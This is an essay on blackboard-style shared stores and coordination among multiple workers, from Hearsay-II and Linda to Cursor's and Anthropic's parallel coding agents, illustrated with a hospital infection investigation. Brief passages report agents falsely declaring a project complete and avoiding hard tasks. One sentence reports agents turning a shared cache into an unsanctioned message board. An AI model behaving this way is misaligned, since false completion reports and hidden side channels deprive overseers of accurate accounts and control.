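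To recognise speech, HARPY moved through the sound from left to right and kept a running score for each promising path. It dropped any path that fell too far behind the best one. More paths survived where the sound was unclear, because their scores were similar. HARPY typically compared only about 3 percent of the nodes with the sound.

HARPY was more accurate and faster than Hearsay-II. In the official comparison of September 1976, HARPY had a semantic error of 5 percent, compared with 9 percent for Hearsay-II. It used 28 million computer instructions per second of speech, compared with Hearsay-II's 85 million. HARPY's test also included both men and women.

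Erman and colleagues think three things explain HARPY's higher accuracy. It was efficient enough to keep considering weak-looking paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. It had better rules for how words blend at their boundaries, which Hearsay-II could have used too. And its builders had tuned it far more, partly because each test took so little computation. Only the efficiency, which also reduced the computation needed for testing, comes from the design itself.

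They considered HARPY's design excellent when the language is simple and tightly constrained and people already know how to solve the problem. They expected trouble with more complex kinds of knowledge, because a builder has to express everything as part of the network, which grows very large as the language becomes richer. A blackboard makes more sense while people are still finding out which specialists they need and how these should interact. Once they have a satisfactory method, they can turn it into a fixed procedure and may no longer need the blackboard's flexibility.

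Likewise, the first time infections appear to rise at the hospital, nobody knows which of the six lines of inquiry will matter to the others. After the episode with the March test, the hospital can put "check for a change of test" at the top of a list, and next year's investigators can begin there without a shared store.

### What HASP kept and changed

According to Nii's survey, many later systems were organised similarly to Hearsay-II. The survey's second part, *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective* (Nii, 1986), divides them into application systems, built around the knowledge needed for one problem, and skeletal systems, which provide the general machinery.

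HASP was a system for finding and identifying ships, especially submarines, using underwater microphones. In *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation*, Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues compare the job to bugging an embassy cocktail party, where many people talk at once, guests wander in and out of range, and the most interesting ones whisper. The team spent its first year learning that it couldn't generate every possible explanation and eliminate the bad ones. It then adopted the blackboard design from Hearsay-II.

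HASP kept Hearsay-II's levels and links. Segments of sound at steady frequencies formed lines, lines formed sets of harmonics, and the harmonics pointed to sources, such as a propeller or an engine, which belonged to vessels. Specialists worked between the levels, and each conclusion had a confidence weight.

Unlike Hearsay-II, HASP maintained a single "current best hypothesis" about the whole stretch of ocean and listed the alternatives inside each entry. In one example, the entry for a vessel gave its class as Cherry with a weight of 8.4, Iris with 6.9, Tulip with 6.2 or Poppy with 4.8. This gave the naval analysts one picture, much like the situation board they already used. The approach works well when the doubt is about what kind of ship is present, but less well when it is about whether there are one or two ships, because each answer needs a different set of entries.

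Hearsay-II worked on a finished recording, but HASP's data kept arriving, so HASP's entries also had to record changes over time. HASP added a new time marker whenever a conclusion changed. A specialist could have the system run it again at a set time, for instance to check whether a sound had persisted.

HASP also had a separate list of things it expected to find but had not yet observed. For example, if a vessel was of the Cherry class, its propeller should show a certain feature. When matching evidence arrived, the system called the specialist that had posted the expectation. Hearsay-II had no good place for such requests. Its builders tried to express requests like "find more words here" as hypotheses, but a hypothesis was meant to be a guess about what somebody said. Erman and Lesser designed a separate type of entry for goals but had not built it when they described it.

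A complete store can still be hard to review. HASP moved between ships as evidence came in, but the analysts wanted only the important reasons for its conclusions, one ship at a time. Listing every step in order didn't help them, so the team added another specialist that searched the history of events, picked out the important ones and put them in an order the analysts could follow.

The MITRE Corporation tested the system against two expert sonar analysts between 1976 and 1978. In one test, its account of the scene was as good as the first analyst's and better than the second's. In another, which included automatic processing of the raw signals, it reported significantly more ships than the analysts did. This happened because the signal-processing program split broad bands of sound into several narrow lines, and specialists at higher levels used these false lines as evidence. The team largely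 fixed the problem by adding rules to the specialist that formed lines.

### The hospital's store

The entries in the hospital investigation serve different purposes, though they don't form a hierarchy like the one from sounds to sentences. An observation is a claim that a reader can check against a source. A hypothesis is a proposed explanation, and it needs evidence for and against it. An open question is a request for something that nobody has found yet, like an item on HASP's list of expectations. A decision changes what people do next, and only the parent should be able to make one.

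The store might look like this after a few days:

| | Type | Entry | Wards and months | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observation | A more sensitive infection test came into use | All, from March | Laboratory notice |
| 2 | Observation | Recorded infections jumped in every ward | All, from March | Table of infections |
| 3 | Hypothesis | A shortage of nurses caused the rise | All, spring | 2, staffing rosters |
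| 4 | Hypothesis | The new cleaning contractor caused the rise | All, spring | 2, cleaning records |
| 5 | Hypothesis | The new test caused the rise | All, from March | 1, 2 |
| 6 | Open question | What share of true infections does each test catch? | All, from March | 5 |
| 7 | Observation | The old test caught 70 in 100, and the new one catches 91 | All, from March | Test manufacturer's data, answers 6 |
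| 8 | Decision | Adjust the counts before comparing them with staffing or cleaning | All, from March | 5, 7 |

The column for wards and months serves the same purpose as the time span in Hearsay-II. A search for anything that affected a particular ward in April returns the change of test along with the nursing shortage. The staffing worker can therefore find both by looking up the period it is already studying, without having to suspect the laboratory. If the parent had arranged the store by topic, the first entry would sit under "laboratory", where the staffing worker would have no reason to look.

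The three hypotheses stay side by side, as in Hearsay-II, because more than one could be true. If the new test explained only 20 points of the 30 percent rise, the nursing shortage might explain some of the rest. The links show what each hypothesis depends on. If somebody finds that the test actually came into use in May, a reader can follow the links from the first entry to the fifth and then to the decision to see what needs rechecking. Each entry would also need a provenance record of who wrote it, when, and what the writer had read beforehand.

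The staffing worker can keep its spreadsheets and false starts private, much as the parser kept its half-finished analyses. But suppose it notices that infections jumped as much in three fully staffed wards as in the others. The worker may see this as only a failed check on the way to a better version of its own hypothesis. It should still post the finding as an observation, because it is evidence against the third entry and the parent could not recover it from the finished answer.

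## Choosing who works next and handling simultaneous writes

Once the entry about the March test is in the hospital's store, several workers could act on it. The staffing and cleaning workers could redo their comparisons, and someone could look up how sensitive each test is. If there is only enough time or money for one of these jobs today, somebody has to choose which one to do. If all the workers go ahead at the same time, two of them may try to change the same entry.

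### How Hearsay-II chose its next step

Hearsay-II usually had far more actions waiting than it had time to run. When a specialist's condition found a suitable pattern on the blackboard, it gave the scheduler two descriptions. The stimulus frame listed the hypotheses that had prompted the action. The response frame roughly described the action's probable changes, such as "new words between 0.7 and 1.5 seconds". The specialist had to run the action to identify the words, but it could give their level and position beforehand. The scheduler used the two frames to calculate a priority, ran the action with the highest one, and went back to the queue.

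Hayes-Roth and Lesser (1976), in *Focus of Attention in a Distributed-Logic Speech Understanding System*, compare this to managing a hunt for oil. The manager can pay geologists, seismologists or drilling teams, all of whom cost money and make mistakes. Five principles guide the spending:

- Competition: if a geologist has already settled whether a site has oil, don't pay a seismologist to settle it again.
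- Validity: put more work into the more credible data.
- Significance: do the most important things first. In speech, these are usually the actions that could produce something close to a complete sentence.
- Efficiency: prefer specialists who are reliable and cheap.
- Goal satisfaction: if the manager wants to know the depth of water at a site, favour anyone whose ordinary work would reveal it.

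To apply the competition principle, the scheduler tracked how good an interpretation the system already had for each moment of the recording. It gave each hypothesis a value that was higher if the hypothesis was longer, better rated or nearer the level of whole sentences. The state at time t, S(t), was the highest value of any hypothesis covering that moment. Hayes-Roth and Lesser suggest picturing S(t) as a surface. An action is worth running if its result would probably raise the surface rather than lie beneath it.

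Here is an example of choosing among three waiting actions. The numbers are invented, and so is the formula, because Hayes-Roth and Lesser specify only that the priority should rise with each factor. The formula multiplies the rating of the action's prompt by the expected value of the action's result, then divides by the lowest value of S(t) in the stretch the result would cover.

| Waiting action | Rating of prompt | Expected value | Lowest S(t) now | Priority |
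|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for words before "and Feldman" | 90 | 80 | 40 | 180 |
| Look for a word in the unexplained middle | 50 | 30 | 10 | 150 |
| Look for another word inside "Feldman" | 95 | 45 | 75 | 57 |

The last action has the best prompt but the lowest priority, because the blackboard already holds a phrase for that stretch worth more than the word the action might find. So the scheduler extends "and Feldman" first. If a specialist had posted a goal of finding words in the middle, and that goal added 40 to the priority of any action that could meet it, the action for the middle would go first, with a priority of 190.

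A scheduler like this can get stuck on a highly rated mistake because it keeps favouring work on whatever looks best. To counter this, Hayes-Roth and Lesser had the scheduler check for stretches where S(t) had stopped rising. After a set time without progress, it kept raising the priority of other actions there until one of them improved the result.

Like the specialists, the scheduler contained no information about which specialists existed, so it could never guarantee that it had found the best answer. HWIM's scheduler, by contrast, had built-in knowledge of its specialists, including the assumption that no word predicted later would be rated higher than the best word from the first pass at the same place. With one of its scheduling methods, this guaranteed that the first complete sentence it built was the highest-rated one it would ever find. Erman and colleagues point out that such a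 guarantee can require a lot of extra searching.

### When priorities helped and when they did harm

In one of two experiments Erman and colleagues report on the order of work, a version of Hearsay-II ran all the waiting conditions, then all the actions they had triggered, and repeated the cycle. It made at least one word error in 48 percent of the test sentences. With priority scheduling, that rate was 29 percent, and the system used less than half the processing time. The order probably affected accuracy because Hearsay-II stopped when it had a good enough sentence or ran out of resources, and a poor order made it more likely to stop before reaching the right sentence.

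The second experiment compared two places to start the search for a whole sentence. Starting from the most promising fragments anywhere in the recording gave an error rate of 33 percent, while starting at the beginning and working left to right gave 53 percent. On sentences that both methods got right, starting from the best fragments took 70 percent as long as working left to right. These figures come from different stages of the system's development, so they can't be compared with the 29 and 48 percent or with Hearsay-II's final results.

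The comparison also changed two things at once, because the left-to-right version started from single words and the other from fragments of several words. HWIM and SRI's system had the opposite result, with some kinds of left-to-right search doing better than starting from the best islands, but their islands were single words. Starting from single-word islands did worse in Hearsay-II too, so the gain seems to have come from starting at a trustworthy place, not simply from being able to start anywhere.

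The same freedom did harm at the lower levels. In earlier versions, as soon as a specialist posted an interesting sound or syllable, others above and below could start working on it. Erman and colleagues found this "ineffective and harmful". The ratings at those levels weren't accurate enough to show which hypotheses deserved attention, and the first set of word hypotheses missed about a quarter of the words actually spoken. The September 1976 version finished all the segments, then all the syllables, then the words, and used priorities only after it had built fragments several words long.

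When several hypotheses had nearly equal ratings, the scheduler usually extended them all at about the same time. It therefore searched more widely where the evidence was ambiguous and delayed choosing until it had more information.

The hospital's parent could schedule the work in much the same way, asking all six workers for their basic observations in a fixed order before deciding which hypothesis deserves the most effort. If it ranked the hypotheses on the first morning, it would be relying on the workers' guesses about their own theories, and the workers might spend three days on the nursing shortage before anyone opened the laboratory's notices.

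### Putting the plan of work on a blackboard

Hearsay-II stored its priorities as numbers inside the scheduler. In *A Blackboard Architecture for Control*, Barbara Hayes-Roth (1985) proposed treating the choice of what to do next as a problem with its own blackboard. Her system, BB1, has one blackboard for the problem and a second for decisions about how to tackle it. Some specialists write only to the second, where they can post a general strategy, narrow it to a focus for the next stretch of work, or withdraw it when it stops being useful. The scheduler rates waiting actions by how well they fit the current decisions.

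In the hospital, a control entry might read "until Friday, prefer jobs that test whether this year's counts are comparable with last year's". Workers would then look up the sensitivity of the tests before comparing staffing. A reviewer who wondered why the staffing work had started late could find the reason and its author in the store. With Hearsay-II's scheduler, the reviewer would have to work out the reason from a list of priorities.

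A control blackboard can also combine different ways of choosing who works next. In *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987) added goal-directed reasoning, in which a system starts from a desired result and looks for actions that would lead to it. They demonstrated this in PROTEAN, a program for working out the structure of proteins. But deliberation takes time, and if the six hospital workers spent hours debating the plan, they would have less time to work on infections.

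### Workers who choose, and planners who assign

Hearsay-II's specialists waited for something to trigger them. A person or an AI agent can instead read the store, decide what needs doing, and claim a job from a list, or a planner can divide and assign the work. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, tried both approaches on very large programming projects and published an account in early 2026.

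Cursor's developers began with agents of equal status because they thought it wouldn't be obvious at the start how to divide a large project. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to let only one agent change the file at a time, but agents held it for too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

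The developers then replaced the lock with a check that rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress. A better lock couldn't have fixed this, because each agent picked its own job and the system had no rule like Hearsay-II's significance principle to make important jobs more attractive than easy ones.

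Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that followed. In one, a planner wrote the whole plan, an executor carried it out with a team of workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held everyone up, and the plan couldn't easily change when new problems appeared. The next version dropped the planner. The executor then had to plan as it went, research, create tasks, check on workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the job was finished. It began sleeping at random, doing the workers' jobs itself, and declaring the project complete when it wasn't.

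In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker takes a single task and works on its own copy of the code. Workers don't communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task one report covering what it did, its findings and its concerns.

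Written messages in this system follow a strict tree. The developers started with a shared file for coordination and ended with almost the same arrangement that left three hospital workers without the fact they needed. The agents still share the code, so a worker that changes how the program stores an image doesn't need to tell its siblings, since they will find the change in the next copy they take. The hospital equivalent would be a shared final report, but the news about the March test might not appear in it until the work was nearly over.

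Cursor's agents spent about a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. At their peak, they made about 1,000 commits, or saved sets of changes, per hour. Lin describes a series of redesigns rather than a controlled trial, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the planners. The developers also rewrote the agents' instructions, which Lin thinks mattered more than the choice of model or the software around it. The failures of the shared file are more informative, because similar ones recurred across many agents.

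### Two workers and one number

Cursor's lock was there to prevent lost updates, a problem that any shared store can have. Suppose an entry gives the number of confirmed infections on a ward as 12. One worker finds 3 more in the paper files, and another finds 5 more in the discharge letters. Both read 12 before either writes. The first writes 15, then the second writes 17, and the first worker's 3 infections are lost. If they write in the other order, the entry ends up as 15 instead of the correct total, 20. The error is easy to miss because both workers added correctly and the final number looks reasonable.

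With a lock, the first worker reserves the entry before reading it, changes 12 to 15, and releases it. The second worker has to wait, then reads 15 and writes 20. Besides making workers wait, locks can cause deadlock, where two workers each hold one entry and wait for the other's, so neither can continue. And if a worker stops while holding a lock, somebody has to notice and release it. A common remedy is to make locks expire, but then the time limit has to be longer than any normal job takes.

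A version check lets both workers carry on. Suppose both read 12 from version 7 of an entry, and one wants to add 3 while the other wants to add 5. The first worker asks the store to write 15 if the entry is still at version 7. The store accepts the change, and the entry moves to version 8. When the second worker tries to write 17 on the same condition, the store rejects it, so the worker reads 15, adds 5 and writes 20. This works well when clashes are rare and redoing the work is quick. A worker that has spent an hour writing an analysis may have to spend another hour redoing it, and the store could reject that write too.

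Workers can also avoid changing the number at all. In an append-only store, the first worker adds an entry for "3 more infections" and the second adds one for "5 more", so neither overwrites the other and any reader can add both to the 12. But if one patient appears in both the paper files and the discharge letters, the total is really 19, so listing the cases would be better than posting counts. An append-only store also keeps getting longer. Cursor told its agents to rewrite their scratchpads frequently instead of adding to them, so that the notes stayed up to date. This keeps the notes short but removes earlier thinking. Cursor's developers could still recover that thinking because they separately logged every message and action with a timestamp.

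The fourth method is merging. Each worker changes a private copy, and a program later compares both copies with the version they started from. If the program treats the entry as a running total, it adds the two workers' increases, 3 and 5, to the original 12 and produces 20. If it treats the entry as ordinary text, as the version-control program Git does, it reports two conflicting changes to the same line, and someone has to resolve them. It merges changes to different lines automatically, which isn't always safe. One worker might change the ward's definition of an infection while another adds five cases that fit only the old definition.

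Cursor's developers first had one agent, called an integrator, merge the workers' changes and check quality. With hundreds of workers, the integrator became a bottleneck, so they removed it and let workers resolve their own conflicts. They also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin reports that without the rule, the number of errors stayed small and steady, though the code then needs a final round of repairs before release. The hospital should be slower to accept this tradeoff, because a wrong infection count is harder to notice than a broken program, which often fails to compile or fails a test.

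A version check on the entry being written can still miss a change to an entry the worker relied on. Suppose the staffing worker reads an entry that gives May as the month of the new test, and uses it to write a hypothesis about nurses. While it is writing, somebody corrects May to March. The version check passes because nobody else has changed the staffing hypothesis, even though that hypothesis is now based on the wrong month. To catch this, the store would have to check the version of every entry the worker had read when it wrote its own, which is called the worker's read set.

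### Linda and the withdrawn entry

David Gelernter's programming language Linda builds protection against lost updates into the way workers take things from the store. Gelernter, in *Generative Communication in Linda* (1985), describes a shared store called tuple space. A tuple is an ordered list of values, such as ("infections", "ward 4", 12). Programs use three basic operations on it:

- *out* adds a tuple, and the program that added it carries on immediately.
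- *in* finds a tuple that matches a pattern, removes it and gives its values to the program. If there is no match, the program waits until one appears.
- *read* works like *in* but leaves the tuple where it is.

A pattern can fix some values and leave others open. A worker could ask for ("infections", "ward 4", any whole number) and receive the 12. No two programs can withdraw the same tuple, so a worker that uses *in* has exclusive use of the count without a separate lock. A second worker that asks for the same count has to wait until the first adds 3 and uses *out* to put back a tuple containing 15. It then withdraws that tuple, adds 5 and puts back 20. This protects the count only if every worker uses *in*. If two workers use *read* and then each put out a new tuple, the store will contain both a 15 and a 17.

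As on a blackboard, the sender and receiver don't have to know about each other. Gelernter stresses that they don't have to run at the same time either, since the sender can finish before the receiver starts.

Linda can also serve as a simple task list. A planner adds tuples such as ("task", "check ward 4"), and each free worker withdraws one. Linda guarantees that only one worker gets each task, but if several tuples match a worker's request, it doesn't specify which one the worker receives. Linda has no built-in priorities like Hearsay-II's, so a programmer who wants them has to put them into the tuples.

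Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, gives a general definition that covers claims, locks and reservations: in every possible state of the store, no two workers hold a claim on the same resource. This rules out two workers on one task, but a system can satisfy the definition even if a worker holds a claim forever and does nothing.

*Read* is the better operation for findings. If the staffing worker withdrew the entry about the March test, the cleaning worker would wait for an entry that was no longer there. Withdrawing also removes evidence of what the store contained, so a team that wanted to review its work would need to log every tuple that went in or out. If a worker crashes after withdrawing the infection count, the count is lost.

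### How locks slowed a parallel Hearsay-II

Hearsay-II's builders planned from early on to run its specialists at the same time on several processors. Fennell and Lesser (1975), in *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving*, tested how well this might work by adapting the program to simulate a multiprocessor machine on their single computer. They used eight specialists from an early version of the system and one recorded sentence.

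A specialist could lock individual hypotheses or a region of the blackboard, defined by certain levels and a span of time. A region lock also stopped other specialists from adding new hypotheses there. To avoid deadlock, a specialist could request all the locks it needed at once, and the system granted them in a fixed order.

Another, less restrictive method was called tagging. A specialist marked the data it was relying on and kept working, while others could still change that data. If they did, the system sent the specialist a warning. Before writing its result, the specialist briefly locked the tagged data and checked for warnings. This resembles the read-set check that would have caught the staffing worker's mistake about May.

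| Simulated processors | Speed-up over one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 3.84 |
| 8 | 4.36 |
| 16 | 4.20 |

The system made good use of its first four processors, but the next twelve added almost nothing. About half of the running time was overhead from running specialists in parallel, so the system needed a twofold speed-up just to match a serial version.

Fennell and Lesser then removed the locks, supplied all the sound at once instead of gradually, and allowed as many processors as the specialists could use. The system kept the equivalent of about 12 processors busy. Most of the gain seems to have come from removing the locks, since in a related test with one more specialist, supplying all the sound at once while keeping the locks raised the figure only from 5.3 to 5.6. The result shows how much work could run in parallel, but a system without locks would have no protection against lost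 updates.

At most 6 percent of attempts to take a lock led to a wait, but with 16 processors each wait lasted about two seconds, close to the average running time of a specialist. Specialists typically started by locking every region they might need and kept the locks until they finished. In one snapshot, a single specialist's region locks were holding up six others.

Tags would have caused fewer delays, but they took more processing and were harder to program. The specialists were not originally written to handle interruptions. A specialist that abandoned a line of reasoning also had to remove all the tags it had placed while pursuing it. Fennell and Lesser used region locks in most of the specialists because the locks were easier to add, and they blame this "excessive use" for most of the lost speed.

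They also suggest that the scheduler could prevent clashes by running actions at the same time only if they need different parts of the blackboard. The response frame already roughly indicates where an action will write. In the hospital, the parent could let one worker revise the ward counts while another works on the cleaning records, and make a second revision of the ward counts wait. But some workers may sit idle, and it isn't always possible to predict which entries a job will need.

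The order of work could also cause delays. In an early version of the simulation, most processors would have little to do until a condition that had waited a long time suddenly triggered a large batch of actions. Fennell and Lesser reduced the problem by raising a condition's priority as more relevant changes built up.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which equal agents got much further than Cursor's had. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing to produce 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed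 the code and was generally impressed.

In the project described in the news report *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, no agent was in charge, and each one picked whatever problem seemed most obvious to work on next. Each agent had its own copy of the code, which it synchronised with a central copy through Git. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file in a folder called "current_tasks" and sent the file to the central copy. When it finished the task, it merged in the other agents' changes, sent its own, and deleted the claim file.

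The claim takes effect only when it reaches the central copy. Suppose two agents each write a file called "parse_if_statement" in their private copies. The first to send it succeeds. Git rejects the second agent's attempt because the central copy has changed, and when that agent fetches the latest version, it finds that the task is taken. The version check therefore acts as a lock, but the lock works only if both agents choose the same name for the task. If the second had called its file "handle_if", Git would have merged the two changes without a conflict, and both agents would have done the same work.

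More generally, according to a lecture at UT Austin, any method of claiming a task works if the claim is atomic, meaning that it either succeeds completely or fails, and the agents' files are kept separate. In the course's own version, agents claim a task by creating a folder, because only one agent can create a folder with a given name.

Carlini's agents may have avoided Cursor's long queues because each claim covered only one task. Cursor's agents all needed the same lock to change one shared file, even when their tasks were unrelated. Hearsay-II's specialists similarly waited for whole regions when they needed only a small part. But the two projects also used different models and instructions, and a C compiler is an unusually clear target that can be tested on many existing programs. Without a trial that changes only the locks, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

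Claim files stopped being much help when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then, the agents had worked on many small tests that failed for different reasons. Compiling the kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini divided the task by using GCC, an established compiler that the agents could treat as correct. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to be in the new compiler's share, so different agents could look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked when the new compiler handled either one alone but failed when it handled both, and the agents had to test for those separately.

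## Getting an entry to the worker who needs it

By the second day, the hospital's store may hold the entry about the March test while the staffing worker still blames the shortage of nurses. The entry helps only if the staffing worker checks the store after the laboratory worker has written it and before sending its own answer. The staffing worker must also find the entry among the others and have enough room left in its context to read it.

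### Ten minutes each with the same document

In late 2018, Ought ran an experiment in which workers could learn what others had done only from a shared workspace. Programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared Google document for notes and a shared code editor before a new one took over. Work on a puzzle ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

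The experiment attracted 103 volunteers, who started 40 problems, worked for about 48 hours in total and solved four. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, though the players spread their time very unevenly. The experimenters thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), only 25 of the problems had five or more turns. Some failures were close. After 13 attempts at one problem, the players' answer was off by 0.00000001.

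One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took up this player's entire ten-minute turn. If each turn adds a page and each page takes a minute to read, the first ten players have 55 of their 100 minutes left for work, and the eleventh has none.

Players dealt with this by putting labels in square brackets and striking through text so that later players would know what to skip. On one problem about prime numbers, the notes became so messy that players spent some turns only tidying them and writing out next steps. The player who had met the ten-page document made the most progress when there was a list of next steps. One item, writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, fitted into ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest of the problem. Ought also recommended writing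 tests for each part of a solution and using some of each turn to plan the next player's. People typically needed several turns to get used to working this way.

The longest relay had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit. Their program recorded which digits a number had already used, but one faulty line marked the first digit as unused, and it was still there when the last player finished. Every player after the line's author could see it, but recognising the mistake required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

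Ought warned that it hadn't rigorously compared the relay with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient at these problems. It also noted that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles under any arrangement, so it is hard to know how many failures came from splitting up the work.

AI agents make a cleaner comparison possible, because an experimenter can hand over the same unfinished job many times. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and had another agent take over from the same files. Some successors received only the files. Others also received the full log of the earlier work, a free-form summary, or a note with fixed headings. When both agents used the same Qwen model, the results were:

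| What the successor received | Median steps to finish | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 53% |
| Files and summary | 53 | 51% |
| Files and structured note | 55 | 51% |

The log made the successor's opening prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with roughly 10,000 for either kind of note. The notes kept most of the saving in steps with this much shorter prompt. The difference in solve rates between the notes and files alone was small enough to be chance. Writing these notes was also easier than writing entries for a shared store, because the author knew exactly which task the reader would be continuing.

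### Looking once, and looking again

The relay players had to open the document because they had no other information. A worker with its own material may never look in the store, or may look too early. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of four AI agents and a small store in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*.

Two of the agents each held half of one calculation. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by a number called C_A. The second had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and multiply the result by C_B. Neither agent had the number it needed to multiply by. The right answer for both was 34 × 39, or 1,326. The other two agents had short sums that they could finish alone.

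The researchers wanted to see what agents would do with a store they hadn't been told was shared. No prompt mentioned other agents, and each agent's instructions described the store as part of its own workspace, for saving intermediate results. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test environments had turned a shared software cache into a message board.

At each step, an agent could list the names of the entries, read an entry, write one, or submit its answer. In the run above, all four agents listed the entries, found none, and wrote their own results. The two partners then listed the entries again, saw the new ones, read each other's numbers, and submitted 1,326.

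The experiment compared this shared store with a private one, which used the same prompts and commands but showed each agent only its own entries. It also tested two versions of one sentence. The full version told agents to keep working through obstacles and to "check your workspace again before submitting", and the shorter version left out the part about checking. One researcher built the experiment, and a second rebuilt it from a written description without seeing the original. The original and the rebuild each had 50 runs per condition. The table gives both results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the original first.

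| Store | Told to check again? | Runs in which an agent read another's entry | Runs in which both partners were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | Yes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Private | No | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Another condition, tested with other models, removed the store altogether. With the smaller GPT-5 nano, joint success fell from 15 of 49 runs to none in the original version and from 8 of 50 to none in the rebuilt version.

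For GPT-6 Astra, removing the instruction to check again did almost as much damage as making the store private. Every partner looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, and the other partner's number typically appeared one step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 partners in the original version and 97 in the rebuilt one looked again after the number appeared, and all of them read it. Without the instruction, none looked again. Some had already submitted an answer, while others were still working. The instruction also affected writing to the store. Without it, about three-quarters of the agents had a partner that never posted its half.

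The effect was less consistent in other models. With GPT-5.4 mini, the number of runs in which an agent read another's entry fell from 33 to 11 in the original version but didn't clearly change in the rebuilt one, where badly formatted replies had eliminated many runs. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely succeeded with or without the sentence, because its agents seldom wrote their halves down. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, it succeeded in 48 and 50 of 50 runs. Across all nine models in the main study, a listing showed an agent somebody else's entry in 501 runs, and in 493 of those an agent went on to read one.

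Finding the entry was easy in this experiment because the store held only a few entries and the task supplied the names C_A and C_B. In an earlier round, where agents could choose their own names, GPT-5 nano's agents often picked "calc" or "temp". Most of what looked like sharing among them happened when one agent overwrote another's entry and the original author then read back the wrong value.

Requiring the hospital's workers to check the shared workspace again before answering would add little work, particularly if they read only the entries added since their last check. The staffing worker would have seen the laboratory worker's entry if it had been posted by the time of that second check. If the entry appeared an hour later, the staffing worker would need another way to learn of it.

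### Triggers and subscriptions

A store can alert workers when something changes, as Hearsay-II did when a new syllable triggered the specialist that proposed words. Modern systems usually do this through publish-subscribe. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (2025) describes agents that subscribe to a topic and are notified of changes, so they don't need to keep checking or know who made them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a blackboard on which agents subscribe to entries with particular names.

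Hearsay-II's builders knew which kinds of entry each specialist needed. The staffing worker would have subscribed to the rosters and the ward table but missed the laboratory's notices, for the same reason that the parent left those cells of its dependency table blank. Subscribing to entries about a period would have caught the March entry, but all eight entries in the example store cover every ward that spring, so the worker would have received all of them. Some systems choose entries for the worker. *Always-On Agents* (2026) mentions routing that selects part of the shared memory for each agent based on its role and a token limit, but the worker's staffing role would not indicate that it needs laboratory news.

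Somebody also has to decide how many alerts to send. *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated environment that changes while they work, has a list of events that may produce notifications and three preset levels of detail. Agents receive notifications at the start of their next step, so an alert can't interrupt an agent in the middle of a long piece of reasoning.

Software can also score how well each entry matches a worker's current task and alert the worker if the best score passes a threshold. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, show why this gets harder as a store grows. If a threshold produces a false alarm 5 percent of the time with eight irrelevant entries, and the scores are independent, each entry has about a 0.64 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of N irrelevant entries passes is then 1 − (1 − 0.0064)^N, which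 is 72 percent for 200 entries. When Chen and Wang replayed long recorded conversations as growing stores, a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms with eight entries produced them 84 to 100 percent of the time with 2,048.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more relevant entries. Suppose the scores of irrelevant entries follow a bell curve, and the relevant entry scores two standard deviations higher on average. If the chance of any false alarm across the whole store stays at 5 percent, the chance of catching the relevant entry is about 30 percent in a store of eight entries and 7 percent in a store of 200.

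A better scoring method can't remove this problem entirely. Chen and Wang proved that if the relevant entry is equally likely to be any of the N, the hit rate is at most α + √(α(1 − α)χ²/N), where α is the false-alarm rate and χ² measures how distinguishable a relevant entry is from an irrelevant one. As N grows, this limit falls towards α, the hit rate of an alert that goes off at random. The limit applies to any method, including a language model that reads every entry.

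One method controls false alarms by comparing the current message's best match in the store with the best matches for the user's earlier messages, and sending an alert only if the current match is unusually good. This kept false alarms between 3 and 6 percent in one set of conversations. But on a test in which the assistant had to remember a constraint when the right occasion came up, methods based on similarity caught at most 9 percent of the constraints while keeping false alarms under control.

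### Searching, and posting a question

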